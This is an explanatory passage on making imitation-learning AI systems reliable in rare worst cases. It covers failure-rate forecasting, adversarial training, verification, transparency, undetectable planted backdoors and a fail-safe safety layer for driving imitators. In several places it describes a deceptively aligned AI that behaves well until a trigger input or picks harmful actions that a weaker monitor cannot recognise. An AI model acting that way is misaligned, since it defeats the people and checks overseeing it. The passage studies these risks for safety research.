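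For example, suppose 1 request in 100 has a *q* of at least one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a *q* of at least one in 10,000. Then −ln *q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as requests become ten times rarer. If the line is extended, −ln *q* falls by a third of its current value with each further factor of ten. The riskiest 1 in 10,000 requests would then have a *q* of at least 0.2%, and the riskiest 1 in 100,000 at least 1.7%.

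Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest *q* among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. For each substance, the test prompts and the deployment prompts all came from one model following one instruction. Real users' prompts are more varied, and attackers change their prompts when earlier ones fail. Jones and colleagues did not study such shifts.

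Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

They explain that the line can be accurate only if the scores keep following it beyond the sample and the sample includes the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. The second condition would often fail at the pharmacy. A sample of 900 requests has a 91% chance of missing the rare combination, which would appear about nine times in 90,000 later requests. A line fitted to the riskiest ordinary requests can't be used to predict how the imitator would handle those nine.

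Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make its own failures easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small sample and a simulated deployment, and penalise the model for the forecast's error. In a game where a chatbot had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. The training can account for failures on a rare kind of input only if the simulated deployment contains that kind, so it would presumably not help with a drug combination that no one has recorded.

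### Christiano's three approaches

Estimating a failure rate doesn't lower it. In his 2018 discussion of worst-case performance, Christiano considered three ways to eliminate catastrophic failures: adversarial training, verification and transparency.

In adversarial training, an adversary (a person or another model) looks for inputs that make the system fail, and the developer trains the system on them until the adversary finds no more. Christiano's main objection is that some failures will always be too hard for the adversary to find. If finding the *N*th failure takes 2^*N* seconds, in his example, a year's search would reach about the 24th failure, and users who together did a million times as much searching would reach about 20 more. The Alignment Research Center adds that a deceptively aligned system could behave well until it receives an input that no tester can produce in advance,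 such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle.

In reply, Christiano proposes making the adversary's job easier. The adversary could use tools that show what the network is computing, or could alter some of the network's internal activations directly instead of looking for an input that produces them. The alterations need limits, since an adversary with full control over the activations could make any network fail. A commenter on his post objected that it would be hard to know whether the adversary had found every kind of failure.

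Verification means trying to prove that no input makes the system misbehave. One difficulty is that proofs about large networks are extremely hard. Christiano answers that developers can train a network to be easy to verify, and that the network may satisfy the property being verified by a wide margin.

The other difficulty is deciding what to prove. For an imitator, the natural property is "does what the pharmacist would do", but nobody can write that down for every request. Christiano suggests using a slow, carefully built model of the human as the specification and proving that a faster system agrees with it. This could make the faster system as reliable as the slow model. But if the slow model also learned from records that lack the rare combination, it might approve the lethal dose too, and the proof would then guarantee that the faster system does the same.

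A specification can instead describe harm. The Alignment Research Center would use a weaker, trusted AI system to judge whether an action is catastrophic, giving it extra time and letting it question the stronger system. The Center acknowledges that the weaker system might be unable to recognise some harmful actions, and that a deceptive system could choose exactly those.

Transparency means examining the network's internal computations. Christiano expects it to reveal malign failures more readily than benign ones. Missing knowledge, such as a drug interaction the network never learned, would be hard to spot because the network may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

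Transparency tools also become less reliable if developers train against what they reveal, because repeated training could remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. Christiano therefore recommends treating a potential catastrophe found with these tools as a near miss, and seriously rethinking the project, unless the developer has great confidence in the tools.

### Flaws that no efficient test can detect

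In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a flaw that no efficient test of its behaviour can detect. So a model that passes every feasible test may still be unsafe in some contexts.

The theorem is about deliberate flaws and doesn't show that ordinary training produces undetectable ones. But tests can't distinguish an imitator with such a deliberate flaw from one trained ordinarily. A hospital that buys an imitator therefore has to trust the seller, control the training, or add a safeguard that works even if the imitator is flawed.

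Estimating risk from a network's structure faces a similar obstacle, because calculating the exact probability of an event is computationally intractable in general. The Alignment Research Center replies that developers don't need exact answers for every possible network. If training made a system seek catastrophe, the training process contains information about how that happened, and an estimator that follows the whole process might use it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that, given the training history, reasoning about a network can match any other way of estimating its behaviour. The conjecture, which they call bold, is unproved, and even if true it would help only those who have the training history.

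### Checking the action instead of the network

Verification is much easier if the proof doesn't have to cover the network. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, built an imitator of human drivers with a safety layer, a final step that replaces any unsafe action with a safe one. At each moment, the system works as follows:

1. A neural network proposes an action, here an acceleration forwards or backwards and one to the side.
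2. The system divides all possible actions into boxes and works out which boxes are entirely safe.
3. If the proposed action lies in a safe box, the system takes it. Otherwise, it moves the action into the nearest safe box.

An action is safe if, after taking it, the car still has a manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop, that avoids a collision whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits on their speed and acceleration. The system stores the last such manoeuvre and carries it out if it finds no safe box at the next step. A car that starts with a safe action therefore always has another one, and the guarantee holds for the whole journey.

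Each box contains infinitely many actions, but the system checks only a few. One version checks the action at the centre and calculates the car's margin, the smallest distance to an obstacle in the worst case. If the margin is 2 metres, and changing the action by one unit can reduce it by at most 1 metre, then every action within two units is also safe. The grid argument for smooth behaviour used the same reasoning but needed a limit on how abruptly the pharmacist's decisions change. Here the limit is on how quickly the margin shrinks, which the developer can calculate from the physics of cars.

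That limit can become too loose to be useful over long periods. If each step can magnify a small difference by 10%, the general bound grows by a factor of nearly 14,000 over 100 steps, and the region that one check covers shrinks by the same factor. The number of boxes also grows exponentially with the number of numerical inputs in each action, and Geiger and Straehle's system is practical because its actions have only two.

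The researchers tested the safety layer on recordings of about 1,500 drivers on a German motorway, replacing one car at a time and replaying the others. Plain imitators crashed or left the road in 11–13% of runs. With the safety layer, the rate was 0.00 to two decimal places. They removed vehicles behind the car and runs that began in an unsafe state, so the result doesn't cover a driver who crashes into the car from behind.

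Developers can also add the layer after training, which takes less computation, but the imitator then has no practice in the situations the layer creates. Geiger and Straehle prove that the imitator's extra error can then grow with the square of the number of steps, whereas training with the layer keeps it proportional to the number of steps. In the motorway experiment, the two approaches were equally safe and imitated the drivers almost equally well.

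The network that proposes the actions can be of any size, because the proof doesn't depend on it. Proofs about networks themselves are still weak at the scale of useful language models. Newhouse and colleagues could prove only an astronomically large Lipschitz bound for a model with 145 million parameters, far fewer than the largest chatbots have.

### Safe but unlike the human

The safety layer's guarantee holds in every state that meets its assumptions, however rare, but it rules out only collisions and leaving the road. The imitator could still brake for no reason or take the wrong exit.

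If the human never takes an action that the safety layer rejects, the layer can't increase the total variation between the imitator and the human in any given state, because it only moves probability away from actions the human never takes. But real drivers sometimes follow other cars too closely to pass a worst-case check. This is probably one reason the imitators with a safety layer ended up about a quarter to a third farther from the human's path, on average, than those without one.

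In the pharmacy, a similar layer could override the imitator's approval and call the pharmacist whenever an order contains a drug combination listed as lethal. If the layer read the drugs and doses from the order that the pharmacy would dispense, no wording of the request could get around it. But it would stop the rare combination only if someone had listed it, and it would not stop the imitator from refusing every safe dose.
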